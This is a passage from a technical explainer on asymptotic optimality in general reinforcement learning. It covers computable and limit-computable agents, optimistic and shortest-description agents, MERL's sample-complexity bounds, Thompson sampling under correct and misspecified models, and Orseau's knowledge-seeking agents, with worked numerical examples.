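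### Can a computer run an optimal agent?

Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, whatever the discount function. Given such a policy, they define an environment that runs the policy's program to compute its next action, then gives a reward of 1 for any other action and 0 for that one. The agent therefore gets 0 at every step when it could have had 1. The environment is computable because the policy is. This construction doesn't work for an incomputable policy, because no program could predict its actions.

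Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a computable policy with access to random numbers could do better, though they thought it unlikely. A small change to their environment rules this out for any policy whose action probabilities a program can calculate. The changed environment has two actions and gives a reward of 1 only for the action that the policy is less likely to take. The agent's expected reward is never more than about 1/2, so it stays at least about 1/2 below the optimum forever.

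It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Lattimore and Hutter note that the hostile environment is about as complex as the agent itself and would be surprising in a non-adversarial world, though another learning agent could be such an environment. They also note that computable agents can succeed in smaller classes of environments. If a program can list all the environments in the class, as it can for Markov decision processes with finitely many states, deterministic transitions and rational rewards, a computer with a source of random numbers can run their weakly optimal agent.

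For the full class, the best we can hope for is a *limit-computable* policy. A program for such a policy produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but there may be no way to tell when it has settled. For example, whether a given program ever halts is limit-computable, because another program can start with the guess "no", run the given program, and change the guess to "yes" if it halts.

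Leike proved that AIXI is not even limit-computable. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and better and better approximations never reveal whether a tie is exact. Policies whose value is within a fixed margin of AIXI's avoid this problem and are limit-computable.

Leike used such approximations to build a limit-computable agent that is weakly optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones. It is a variant of BayesExp, an agent that switches to exploration whenever it expects to learn enough. At step t, its plan for collecting reward falls short of the Bayes-optimal value by at most 2^(−t), and its plan for gathering information may also have a small error that shrinks over time. Both errors go to zero, so they do not affect the average gap in the limit.

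The theorem needs a computable sequence of margins ε_t that shrinks to zero slowly enough that H_t(ε_t)/(t·ε_t) also tends to zero. With geometric discounting, ε_t = 1/√t works. At γ = 0.9 and step 1,000,000, the margin is 0.001, the horizon is 66 steps and the ratio is 0.066.

The environment that defeats computable policies cannot defeat this one, because it would have to compute the agent's final choice before giving a reward, and it has no way to determine which guess is final. For the same reason, nobody could run the agent exactly. Stopping the program after any finite time gives only its current guess, which may still change.

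### What researchers have proved for each agent

The weak form still seems to be unproved for Thompson sampling with geometric discounting. In 2016, Leike and colleagues proved only the in-mean form and explicitly left the weak form open, as did Leike's thesis. Cohen and colleagues call Thompson sampling weakly optimal in both their 2019 and 2020 papers, but cite only the 2016 paper. The example with the weights 1/(t(t+1)) shows that any proof would need a condition on the horizon.

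Optimistic agents act on the most favourable hypothesis they have not yet rejected. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves results for finite and compact classes of environments, and its agent for finite classes eventually acts optimally at every step. Kim and Lee's AIQI predicts its own future reward directly instead of modelling the environment, and takes random actions at a small constant rate. For any ε > 0, suitable parameters make it strongly asymptotically ε-optimal.

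| Agent | Class of environments | Form of optimality | Condition on the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | All computable | None (fails even the weak form) | Failure proved for computable horizons |
| Optimistic agent | Any finite class | Optimal at every step from some point on | Geometric discounting |
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent with random bursts | All deterministic computable | Weak | Geometric discounting |
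| Thompson sampling | Any countable class | In mean, but not strong | None |
| BayesExp | Any countable class | Weak | Never shrinks, and grows more slowly than t |
| Leike's limit-computable agent | All computable | Weak | H_t(ε_t)/(t·ε_t) → 0 for some computable ε_t → 0 |
| Inq | All computable | Strong | Bounded |
| AIQI | Any environment for which its predictor has a grain of truth | Strong, up to a chosen ε | Geometric discounting |

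## What guarantees do optimistic and shortest-description agents give?

An agent can learn by acting on one hypothesis at a time instead of averaging over all of them. It picks an environment that fits its history, acts as if that environment were real, and picks another when a percept contradicts it. In a deterministic class, one wrong prediction rules an environment out. The agent's performance depends on which of the remaining environments it picks.

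### Acting on the first hypothesis that fits

Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent picks the first environment consistent with its history from a fixed list. The proof works for any ordering of the list. If the list runs from short descriptions to long ones, the agent acts on the simplest explanation of its history, which makes it a *shortest-description* agent.

This rule is not enough by itself. Suppose the list starts with two environments in which the left button always gives a reward of 1/2. The right button gives 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, and the second is the true environment. The agent acts as if the first were true, so it presses left and receives the 1/2 it expected. Because this never contradicts the first environment, the agent presses left forever, with an optimality gap of 1/2.

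Lattimore and Hutter therefore add bursts of random exploration. At each step t, the agent starts a burst with probability 1/t and chooses actions by coin toss for about ln t steps. Its first press of the right button rules out the false environment. On average, the agent spends about 100 of its first million steps in bursts, and the share of its time spent exploring tends to zero.

Isolated random actions would not be enough, because some prizes require a run of presses. If the agent tossed a coin for its action at step t with probability 1/t, independently of other steps, it would start a run of three right presses at step t with probability about 1/(8t³), so it might never complete one. With bursts, the probability is about 1/(8t), and such runs keep occurring. The bursts must keep getting longer because other environments require longer runs.

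The agent changes its hypothesis only finitely often, because it only moves down the list and never passes the true environment. Its final hypothesis may be false, but the resulting losses shrink to zero on average. If the value of the best plan under this hypothesis is too high, the agent discovers the error by following the plan. If the value of a better plan is too low in a fraction of time steps that doesn't shrink to zero, infinitely many exploration bursts start at such steps. With probability one, the random actions in some burst match the better plan for a whole effective horizon, and the result contradicts the hypothesis.

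This can take an extremely long time. Suppose pressing the right button 20 times in a row, without reward, unlocks a reward of 1 forever. At γ = 0.99 this plan is worth about 0.82, compared with 0.5 for pressing left. But the bursts don't last 20 steps until about step 180 million, and the expected number of successful runs doesn't reach one until a step whose number has more than 600 digits.

In noisy environments, a single percept rarely rules out a hypothesis. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe a version that balances simplicity against fit by choosing the environment ν that minimises

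K(ν) − λ · Σ_k log ν(e_k | h_k, a_k),

where λ sets how much the fit counts. Take λ = 1 and logarithms to base 2. One hypothesis has a 10-bit description and gave each percept so far a probability of 1/2. Another has a 30-bit description and gave each a probability of 3/4. Each percept adds 1 to the first total and about 0.415 to the second, so the agent switches to the longer description after 35 percepts.

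Aslanides and colleagues tested a deterministic version without bursts in a 10-by-10 maze with a reward dispenser on an unknown tile. It clearly outperformed an approximate Bayes-optimal agent with a uniform prior, which often went deep into the maze before checking the nearby tiles. The programs for the possible environments differed only in the dispenser's position, so they ranked the programs by tile number, which put tiles near the agent's starting point first. This is weak evidence for preferring short descriptions in general, because the ranking happened to suit the maze and the planner looked only six steps ahead, which handicapped the Bayesian agent.

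The shortest-description agent did not need bursts in this maze because each hypothesis put the dispenser on a particular tile. To act on a hypothesis, the agent had to go to that tile, where it would find out whether the hypothesis was true.

### Acting on the most favourable hypothesis

An *optimistic* agent gets the same benefit in any finite deterministic class by acting as if it were in the remaining environment where it could earn the most. With the two buttons above, it first assumes that the right button pays 1 and presses it. If the button pays nothing, the agent loses one step's reward and switches to the left button.

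*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* introduced this agent, and *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) developed the theory further. The true environment always remains in the class, so the highest value across the remaining environments is at least the true optimal value. If the chosen environment's predictions come true, the agent receives that value, even if the environment is not the true one. If they do not, the agent rules that environment out.

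With geometric discounting, the agent has no reason to change its choice of environment before a contradiction. All remaining environments agree about the rewards so far, so if another one now allowed a higher return, it would also have allowed a higher return at the start, through a plan that began with the same actions.

This gives a bound on the number of bad steps. Let ℓ be the effective horizon for ε, so that γ^ℓ = ε. If the chosen environment predicts the next ℓ steps correctly, the agent collects everything it expected over those steps, and later disappointments can lower its value by at most ε. Its optimality gap can therefore exceed ε only during the ℓ steps before a contradiction. With N environments in the class, there are at most N − 1 contradictions, so the number of steps with a gap above ε is at most

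(N − 1) · ln ε / ln γ ≤ (N − 1) · ln(1/ε) / (1 − γ).

If there are ten buttons and exactly one works, N = 10. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, ℓ is about 44 and the bound is 9 × 44 = 396 steps. If the working button gives a reward of 1 at every press, the agent presses at most nine wrong buttons before finding it. If the working button gives a reward only from the 20th consecutive press onwards, each wrong button takes 20 presses to rule out. The search can then take 180 steps, with the gap above 0.01 at every step.

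The bound limits how many bad steps there are but not when they happen. A candidate environment may predict correctly for a billion steps before its first error.

Sunehag and Hutter also use optimism to explain when AIXI succeeds. If the optimal value in its mixture is at least the true optimal value from some point on, AIXI's optimality gap tends to zero. This is because AIXI's actual value approaches the value it expects, by on-policy convergence, and the expected value is at least the true optimal value. The earlier agent with two levers failed this condition because it expected a value of 0.6 when 1 was available.

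### Noisy environments and endless lists

The optimistic agent needs a different rule for ruling out noisy environments. Sunehag and Hutter remove an environment when the probability it assigns to the history falls below a fraction z of the highest probability assigned by any environment in the class. The agent chooses the most favourable environment again at every step, because a noisy environment can stop being the most favourable without being wrong.

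This rule can remove the true environment by bad luck. The chance that the history ever becomes 1/z times as probable under a given false environment as under the true one is at most z, by the argument that keeps the true environment's posterior weight from vanishing. The chance that any of the N − 1 false environments causes the true one's removal is therefore at most z(N − 1). With N = 10 and z = 0.001, this bound is 0.9%.

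A smaller z is safer, but the agent takes longer to remove false hypotheses. If an arm pays out on half of its pulls, removing a hypothesis that it pays out on 90% takes an average of roughly 15 pulls at z = 0.001 and 28 at z = 0.000001. False environments that the agent never removes end up making the same predictions as the true one about the results of the agent's own behaviour. So with probability at least 1 − z(N − 1), the optimality gap tends to zero, though the theorem gives no rate.

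Plain optimism can fail when the class of environments is infinite. Suppose the left button gives a reward of 1/2 and the right button always gives 0, but for every number i the class includes an environment where the right button gives 1 from the i-th press on. After 50 presses of the right button without reward, the class still contains an environment where the 51st gives 1, so the optimistic agent keeps pressing it forever and never gets any reward.

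Sunehag and Hutter's remedy is to start with a finite set of environments and introduce the others slowly. If the agent has introduced at most √t environments by step t, it can waste at most about 1,000 of its first million steps on the right button. More generally, they prove that the agent is weakly optimal in any countable deterministic class if the number of environments introduced grows more slowly than t. They give the formal proof for agents that care only about the next reward and sketch the extension to geometric discounting. A slower schedule leads to fewer mistakes once the true environment is in the set, but it also adds that environment later. On the √t schedule, the environment at position 2,000 on the list is introduced at step 4,000,000 at the earliest. They have no such result for noisy environments because they could not bound how long each new environment misleads the agent.

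### Counting mistakes when rewards are noisy

An algorithm's *sample complexity* is an upper bound on the number of steps at which its optimality gap exceeds ε. The bound must hold with probability at least 1 − δ in every environment of the class. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) proves such a bound for MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning) in any finite class of noisy environments.

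Among the best policies for each remaining environment, MERL finds the one whose predicted value differs most between two of those environments. If the difference is more than ε/4, MERL follows that policy for about one effective horizon and compares the reward it collects with both predictions. Otherwise, it takes one step with the best policy for the first remaining environment. That policy is nearly optimal in the remaining environments, because each policy under consideration has roughly the same value in all of them.

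The true value lies between the two extreme predictions, so at least one of them is wrong by more than ε/8. A single noisy trial isn't enough to identify which, so MERL keeps a running total of each environment's errors and removes an environment when its total is too large to be due to chance. Algorithms for small Markov decision processes estimate the probability of each percept by counting. MERL can't do this because no history occurs twice, so it tests predictions of total reward instead.

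Leaving out smaller logarithmic factors, the number of bad steps is at most of order

N / (ε²(1 − γ)³) · log²( N / (δε(1 − γ)) ).

Here ε is measured on a scale where values go up to 1/(1 − γ). If values are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the main factor becomes N/(ε²(1 − γ)). The factor has this form because there are N environments to test, detecting an error of size ε in noisy rewards takes about 1/ε² trials, and each trial lasts about 1/(1 − γ) steps.

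The constants in the proof are very large. For N = 10, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and a gap of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, the full formula allows more than 10 trillion bad steps, compared with 198 in the deterministic bound for the same gap.

No algorithm can do much better than MERL for every class of N environments. Lattimore and colleagues construct a class with N actions in which a different action is slightly better than the rest in each environment. Any algorithm must take on the order of N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · log(1/δ) bad steps on this class, which matches MERL's limit except for logarithmic factors.

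However, a low count of bad steps is not always a good sign, because once an agent is in a trap, none of its later steps count as bad. Lattimore and colleagues consider this a failure of the criterion.

Sunehag and Hutter object to the way MERL explores. If one option is certain to give a reward of 0.9 and another gives between 0 and 0.3, MERL may test the second because its value is more uncertain, even though it cannot be better. They combine MERL's removal rule with optimistic choice, which avoids such tests. They prove a similar limit for agents that maximize only the next reward, and conjecture that it also holds for agents that take later rewards into account.

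Some infinite classes also have a finite limit. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in value that any policy could have after any history. If the class is *compact* under this distance, finitely many balls of radius ε cover it. A modified MERL tests the balls instead of single environments, and the number of balls replaces N in the formula. The guarantee then applies to gaps above 2ε.

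### Why finite Markov decision processes are easier

A limit proportional to N is useless for many ordinary problems. In a Markov decision process with 10 states, 2 actions, known rewards and deterministic transitions, each of the 20 state-action pairs can lead to any of the 10 states, so there are 10^20 possible environments.

An agent can learn much faster here because one observation rules out many environments at once. Sunehag and Hutter formalize this with *laws*, rules that predict part of the next percept. In this example, each law predicts the next state for one action in one state. There are 200 such laws, and 20 of them make up a complete environment. Each contradiction removes at least one false law, so an optimistic agent meets at most 180 contradictions, whereas the bound based on the number of environments allows almost 10^20.

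When transitions are random, researchers usually measure *regret*, the reward lost compared with the best policy. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) study learning over K episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions. They show that if an algorithm's regret is at most of order √(SAH³K), then about SAH³/ε² episodes are enough to find a policy within ε of the best, ignoring logarithmic factors. These formulas depend on the number of state–action pairs (20 in the example above), whereas MERL's formula depends on the number of environments.

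Chen and colleagues report that researchers have worked out the statistical limits for such episodic problems, even when data are very scarce. A new episode also lets the agent start over after a mistake. The discounted version, in which a single run continues forever, is still not fully solved.

The class of all computable environments has no such limit, as a guessing game shows. At each step the agent presses one of two buttons. A fixed sequence determines which button is correct, and the agent gets reward 1 for pressing it and 0 otherwise. The class includes this game for every sequence that starts with n arbitrary choices and then stays on the left button forever. Averaged over all 2^n possible beginnings, any agent, even a randomised one, gets exactly 1/2 per step during the first n steps, when it could have got 1. Its average optimality gap is therefore close to 1/2, except near the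 end of this stretch. The gap is never more than 1, so on average it must exceed 0.1 at about 40% or more of these steps, and for at least one beginning the agent does no better than this average. Since n can be any number, no finite limit on bad steps holds for the whole class. Yet an agent that always presses left makes only finitely many mistakes in each of these environments.

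## Why does Thompson sampling learn to act optimally?

*Thompson sampling* picks one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its posterior weight, and acts on it. Shortest-description agents and optimistic agents also act on one hypothesis at a time, but shortest-description agents pick the simplest one that fits, and optimistic agents pick the most favourable one.

This is enough to make the bandit agent try its risky arm again. The agent stopped pulling that arm after two failures, when it still believed with probability 0.2 that the arm was good. A Thompson sampler with this belief has a one-in-five chance on each draw of acting as if the arm were good. Its belief doesn't change while it leaves the arm alone, so the chance stays the same on every draw, and it eventually returns to the arm with probability one.

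### The algorithm and its history

William Thompson proposed the method for bandits in 1933. In 2000 Malcolm Strens applied it to Markov decision processes, without a theoretical analysis. Strens suggested keeping each drawn hypothesis for one episode, or for about as many steps as the agent needs to plan ahead. Leike and colleagues follow this advice in their version for general environments. At step t, the agent

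1. draws an environment ρ from its posterior,
2. follows the optimal policy for ρ for H_t(ε_t) steps, and
3. draws again from the posterior it has by then.

The margins ε_t can be any sequence that decreases to zero. As ε_t shrinks, the agent keeps each hypothesis for longer. At γ = 0.9, it keeps a hypothesis for 44 steps when ε_t is 0.01 and 66 steps when ε_t is 0.001.

Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, were the first to propose Thompson sampling for general environments, with a new draw at every step. They imagined a designer who has a tailor-made agent for each possible environment but doesn't know which environment is real. They looked for the single agent whose behaviour stays closest, on average, to that of the right tailor-made agent. Thompson sampling is the unique answer if the agent's own past actions don't count as evidence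 about the environment.

On simulated bandits with ten levers, Thompson sampling eventually did about as well as the Gittins index, which earned more early on but took several hours to compute. An agent that sometimes pulled a random lever levelled off at choosing the best lever only about 60% of the time. In a small grid world, Thompson sampling started slowly but reached an average reward of 0.358, against 0.306 for the best of three versions of a standard learning method.

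Ortega and Braun proved that the agent's action probabilities converge to those of the right tailor-made agent with probability one, but they needed three assumptions:

- The class of hypotheses is finite.
- The evidence for or against each hypothesis stays within a fixed distance of its expected total. Taken literally, this excludes even ordinary coin tosses, whose random fluctuations add up without limit.
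- If two hypotheses make the same predictions under the policy that is best in one of them, they recommend the same actions in the long run. The earlier environments "plain" and "jackpot" break this condition. They agree about the left lever, which is best in "plain", but the right lever is best in "jackpot".

Leike and colleagues dropped all three assumptions, and their theorem holds even in environments with traps. But it establishes only optimality in mean, not convergence with probability one.

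### Why wrong hypotheses don't last

In Cohen and colleagues' intuitive explanation, the true environment never loses all its posterior weight, so the agent samples it infinitely often and gains unlimited experience of the policy that is actually best. A hypothesis that keeps mispredicting this experience loses its weight.

Leike sorts the possible environments into those whose optimal policy is also nearly optimal in the true environment, those that overestimate the true optimal value, and those that underestimate it. When the agent draws an environment that overestimates the value, it follows that environment's optimal policy and gets less reward than predicted. An underestimate is harder to detect, because the agent may get exactly the reward predicted. The agent detects it by drawing an environment from the first group and getting more reward than the underestimating environment allows.

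In the two-lever example, after many pulls of the left lever, the agent gives "plain" a weight of 0.9 and "jackpot", the true environment, a weight of 0.1. Acting on "plain" never refutes it. But a Thompson sampler has a 0.1 probability of drawing "jackpot" each time it samples. When it does, it pulls the right lever and receives a reward of 1, which is impossible under "plain". The chance of not drawing "jackpot" in 44 samples is 0.9^44, or about 1%.

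Leike says this argument is easy to make rigorous for deterministic classes. In a noisy environment, disappointing rewards may just be bad luck, so the general theorem needs a different proof.

### The proof

The proof starts from the facts that each environment's posterior weight converges with probability one and that the true environment's weight does not converge to zero. Therefore, from some point on, a finite set of environments holds nearly all the weight, and each environment in the set keeps at least some minimum weight w_min > 0.

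The next step is to show that the survivors agree about what will happen to the agent. Let D(ρ, ξ | h) be the total variation distance between the forecasts of ρ and of the mixture ξ for the agent's own future behaviour. Its posterior average is

F(h) = Σ_ρ w(ρ | h) · D(ρ, ξ | h).

If ρ generates the data, the forecasts of ρ and the mixture ξ merge. Averaging over all environments shows that the expected value of F under ξ tends to zero. The expected value under the true environment μ is at most 1/w(μ) times as large, so it tends to zero too. Late in the run, nearly all the posterior weight is therefore very likely to lie on environments whose forecasts almost match those of μ.

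So far, this is only on-policy convergence, which also holds for a Bayes-optimal agent. But at any step, a Thompson sampler has a probability of at least w_min² of following any given survivor's optimal policy for the whole of the coming horizon. The w_min is squared because the horizon can run from the current stretch into the next, in which case the agent must draw the same survivor twice. If two environments give different outcome probabilities under that policy, the difference under the agent's own behaviour is at least w_min² times as large.

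Suppose w_min = 0.1, and the forecasts of a survivor ρ and the truth μ for the agent's own behaviour differ by at most 0.0001. Their forecasts for any survivor's optimal policy then differ by at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. If ε_t = 0.01, rewards beyond the horizon add at most another 0.01, so the policy's values under ρ and μ differ by at most 0.02.

Write V_ν(π) for the value of policy π in environment ν from the current history, and π_ν for the policy that is optimal in ν. Then

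V_μ(π_μ) ≤ V_ρ(π_μ) + 0.02 ≤ V_ρ(π_ρ) + 0.02 ≤ V_μ(π_ρ) + 0.04.

The outer inequalities hold because ρ and μ nearly agree about both policies, and the middle one holds because π_ρ is the best policy in ρ. An agent that draws ρ therefore loses at most 0.04 by acting on it, even if ρ is false. As the forecasts come closer together, this bound tends to zero, and so does the chance of drawing an environment to which the argument doesn't apply. The gap is always between 0 and 1, so its expected value tends to zero as well.

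The proof gives no rate of convergence, because the agent cannot determine w_min or when the weights have settled. The proof divides by prior weights, so it does not extend to smooth priors like the one in Ortega and Braun's bandit test. Leike and colleagues also derive a bound on total regret for environments that let an agent recover from its mistakes.

### Refuting a dogmatic hypothesis

Thompson sampling also overcomes dogmatic priors. The earlier prior gives 99% of its weight to twins, which are environments that give zero reward forever after any departure from "always press left". With this prior, a Bayes-optimal agent never presses the right button, even though that button actually gives a reward of 1.

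A Thompson sampler plans for one sampled environment at a time, so it doesn't average the threat into its plans. In 99 draws out of 100 it picks a twin and presses left. Otherwise it picks an environment without the threat. If the true environment has half the combined weight of the environments without the threat, each draw picks it with probability 0.005. On average, the agent presses the right button within about 200 draws, or 8,800 steps at 44 steps per draw. It then receives a reward of 1 where every twin predicted 0, so all the twins lose their weight at once.

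A more extreme prior lengthens the wait but cannot make it endless, as long as the true environment has positive weight. But if the threat were real, an agent that sampled an environment without it could lose all future reward.

Thompson sampling works even if one of the hypotheses is the Bayesian mixture ξ itself. Leike and Hutter's larger class contains ξ, and Leike and colleagues point out that ξ can have a prior weight arbitrarily close to 1, and that this weight never changes. With a weight of 99%, the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy in 99% of its draws. The theorem still applies, so the other 1% must provide the exploration that this policy lacks.

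### Committed to a bad plan

Thompson sampling fails to be strongly optimal because it commits to its plans. In a simplified version of the example from Leike and colleagues, an agent can stay at home and get a reward of 1/2 at every step, or go into a corridor for a reward of 0. From the corridor it can turn back, which gives 0 for one step and 1/2 from then on, or it can walk on to a door. In the true environment the door is always locked, and walking on gives 0 for at least two steps before the agent can earn 1/2 again. In each of the other environments, the door unlocks after some step k, and the reward behind it is large enough to justify the walk.

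The agent can never rule out that the door has unlocked since its last attempt, so with probability one it keeps going back. Each time, it draws an environment with an unlocked door and steps into the corridor. From there, turning back is worth γ/2 in the true environment. But the agent has committed to its plan for a whole horizon, so it walks on, which is worth at most γ²/2. The gap is therefore at least

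(γ − γ²)/2,

or 0.045 at γ = 0.9, and this happens infinitely often.

The expected gap still tends to zero because the walks become rare. Suppose the unlocking date has the same prior as the unknown date in the earlier example, with a probability of 1/2 that it never comes. After a failed attempt at step 1,000, all later dates together have a probability of 1/1003. Each draw has at most this chance of leading to another walk, so on average the agent makes at least about 1,000 draws before it tries again, which takes at least 44,000 steps at 44 steps per draw.

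An agent that drew again in the corridor would almost certainly draw an environment where the door is locked, and turn back. Leike and colleagues expect, but did not prove, that drawing at every step would make Thompson sampling strongly optimal under strong assumptions about the discount function.

Frequent draws make it harder to test long plans. In the corridor, an agent that draws at every step would need to draw a hypothesis in which the door is unlocked twice in a row. After the failure at step 1,000, the chance of this is at most about one in a million at each step. Suppose a plan takes 20 steps, and only one hypothesis, with a weight of 0.1, recommends any of them. An agent that draws once per horizon carries out the plan with probability 0.1 per draw. An agent that draws at every step must draw that hypothesis 20 times in a row, which has probability 10^−20. Leike calls drawing at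 every step very inefficient in practice.

Long commitments waste steps as well. If "plain" is true and the agent draws "jackpot", it pulls the dead right-hand lever 44 times, although the first pull proves "jackpot" false. Drawing again after any contradiction would save 43 of these pulls. This wouldn't help in the corridor, because nothing contradicts the plan until the agent reaches the door.

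### What the agent leaves unexplored

Thompson sampling only tries plans that are optimal in some environment it might draw. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 0.6 in every hypothesis, and a third lever gives 0.1 in some and 0.3 in others. Pulling the third lever is not optimal under any hypothesis, so the agent never learns its reward, and it loses no reward as a result. BayesExp explores to gain information, so it would learn the third lever's reward. Leike and colleagues therefore describe Thompson sampling's exploration as more reward-oriented.

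However, a Thompson sampler ignores actions whose only use is to provide information. Suppose one of ten buttons gives a reward of 1 at every press, the others give nothing, and a sign names the working button. Reading the sign takes one step and earns nothing. Each hypothesis already specifies the working button, so reading the sign wastes a step under all of them, and the agent never does it. If all ten buttons are equally likely to work, the agent tries an average of 4.5 wrong ones and presses each 44 times, which takes about 200 steps. It still becomes optimal, but its average reward under the prior can be far below that of a Bayes-optimal agent.

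### When no hypothesis is true

The theorem requires the true environment to be in the class. Otherwise, the posterior weights may not converge, because their convergence under ξ guarantees convergence in the true environment only if ξ gives that environment positive weight.

In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) study Thompson sampling when all of the agent's models may be wrong. The agent chooses among a few actions and draws a new model from a finite set at every step. In one application, a firm sets prices while misjudging how strongly customers react to them.

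Suppose the firm believes that sales at price p are either 6 − p (high demand) or 4 − p (low demand), plus random noise. Revenue is highest at a price of 3 under the high-demand model and 2 under the low-demand model. The table compares the two models' predictions with two possible true demand curves, a steep one (7.5 − 2p) and a shallow one (3.75 − 0.5p).

| Price | High-demand prediction | Low-demand prediction | True average sales, steep curve | True average sales, shallow curve |
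|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.75 |

When the noise is normally distributed, the firm's beliefs move on average towards the model whose prediction is closer to the true average. If the true curve is steep, charging 3 produces evidence for the low-demand model, which recommends 2. Charging 2 produces equally strong evidence for the high-demand model, which recommends 3. Dai and colleagues call this *self-defeating* and prove that the beliefs never settle, however much data the firm collects. In this example, the firm charges each price half the time in the long run. Average revenue is 4.5 at a price of 3 and 7 at a price of 2, so the firm earns 1.25 less per period than if it always charged 2.

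If the true curve is shallow, each price produces evidence for the model under which that price is optimal. In this *self-confirming* case, the firm eventually settles on one price permanently, and which one depends on early luck. It may settle on the low price, which brings in 5.5 per period, even though the high price brings in 6.75.

In a third case, *uniform dominance*, one model fits better at both prices and the beliefs converge to it. Dai and colleagues report no lasting loss in this case, but that is true only if the better-fitting model also recommends the better action. If the true demand curve is 8.5 − 2p, the high-demand model fits better at both prices, so the firm ends up charging 3 and earning 7.5 per period, although charging 2 would earn 9.

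These patterns can also occur with methods other than Thompson sampling. Dai and colleagues note that the direction in which each price moves the firm's beliefs depends on the models and the true demand, not on how the firm chooses its prices.

With more models, the agent's beliefs can keep moving among all of them only if the average effects of the recommended actions can cancel out. Dai and colleagues show that if these effects are random and symmetric around zero, the chance that they can cancel out among m models is 2^(1−m), or 1 in 512 for ten models. In a large class, the agent should therefore usually discard models until only one remains, or a small group among which its beliefs keep moving.

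## How does an agent explore by seeking information?

A *knowledge-seeking* agent values only information. Suppose only one of ten buttons works and a sign names it. This agent would read the sign first, while a Thompson sampler would ignore it. If all ten buttons are equally likely to work, reading the sign provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while pressing one button provides about 0.5 bits on average. Because the agent receives no reward, it doesn't have to balance exploring against exploiting.

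Laurent Orseau proposed the first universal agent of this kind in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) and published a journal version in 2014. AIXI depends on a teacher who defines its task through rewards, and Orseau wanted an agent that needed none. He places this agent halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff's theory of prediction.

### Seeking unlikely observations

Orseau's agents prefer percepts that are improbable under the mixture ξ. Aslanides and colleagues call the two main versions Square and Shannon. The utility of a sequence of percepts is −ξ(percepts) for Square and −log₂ ξ(percepts) for Shannon.

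This works in a deterministic class because an unexpected percept always rules out hypotheses. Suppose four equally likely hypotheses remain, and two predict a 0 after some action while the other two predict a 1. Either result rules out two hypotheses, and the Shannon agent scores 1 bit. An action on which the hypotheses split three to one scores 0.811 bits on average, and an action for which all four predict the same percept scores 0. The Square agent ranks the three actions in the same order, with average scores of −0.5, −0.625 and −1.

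Orseau proved that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes the Shannon agent as strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Optimality here refers to the agent's goal of gaining knowledge, so the result doesn't conflict with the theorem that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal for reward.

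### Why coin flips capture the first agents

In a noisy environment, an agent can receive an improbable percept and learn nothing from it. Suppose the agent can either flip a coin or pull a lever, and has two hypotheses that it considers equally likely. The coin is fair under both, but the lever gives a reward on 90% of pulls under one and on 30% under the other.

The mixture gives each result of the flip a probability of 1/2, so the Shannon agent scores 1 bit per flip. The mixture gives the first pull of the lever a 0.6 probability of paying, so that pull scores 0.971 bits on average. No experiment with two possible results can average more than 1 bit per step, so the Shannon agent flips the coin forever and never finds out how often the lever pays. The Square agent does the same. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*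 (2013), Orseau says that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television screen forever.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, solved this problem with an agent that maximises expected *information gain*. The information gain from a percept is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the agent's old beliefs to its new ones,

Σ_ν w_new(ν) · log₂( w_new(ν) / w_old(ν) ),

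which is zero if the beliefs stay the same and positive otherwise. If the lever pays, the weights of the two hypotheses move from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.25, a gain of 0.189 bits. If it does not pay, they move to 0.125 and 0.875, a gain of 0.456 bits. The expected gain is

0.6 · 0.189 + 0.4 · 0.456 ≈ 0.296 bits.

A coin flip leaves the weights unchanged, so its gain is zero and the agent pulls the lever.

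The same figure comes from subtracting the noise from the total uncertainty about the next percept, which is 0.971 bits. The noise is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. It is 0.469 bits under the first hypothesis and 0.881 under the second, an average of 0.675, so the difference is 0.296 bits. In a deterministic class there is no noise to subtract, so the Shannon agent and the information-seeking agent behave identically.

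Leike and Aslanides et al. instead define information gain as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The two definitions give the same expected value but can differ for a single percept. If a surprise moves the weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy rises by 0.531 bits, so the information gain is negative under this definition, while the divergence is 0.737 bits.

Leike also describes how the Shannon agent can fail without a competing source of noise. Some programs in AIXI's usual class may stop producing percepts, so the probabilities of the next percept can add up to less than 1. In Leike's example, one action produces a percept with probability 0.1, and that percept reveals which of two environments the agent is in. Another action has a 0.5 probability of producing a percept that is the same in both environments. The entropy formula counts only percepts that arrive,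 so it gives the first action 0.432 bits and the second 0.5. The agent therefore chooses the second action, from which it learns nothing. Leike avoids the problem by assuming that the mixture's probabilities add up to 1.

### Learning about actions never taken

A Bayes-optimal agent learns to predict the results of its own behaviour. Orseau and colleagues proved that their agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which is called *off-policy prediction*. This holds because the agent can gain only a limited amount of information.

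The limit is the entropy of the prior,

Ent(w) = Σ_ν w(ν) · log₂( 1/w(ν) ).

In the earlier example with two levers, the environments "plain", "jackpot" and "poor" have prior weights of 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50, so the entropy of the agent's beliefs is about 1.23 bits. Under any policy, the agent can expect to gain at most this much information over its whole future, because the entropy cannot fall below zero.

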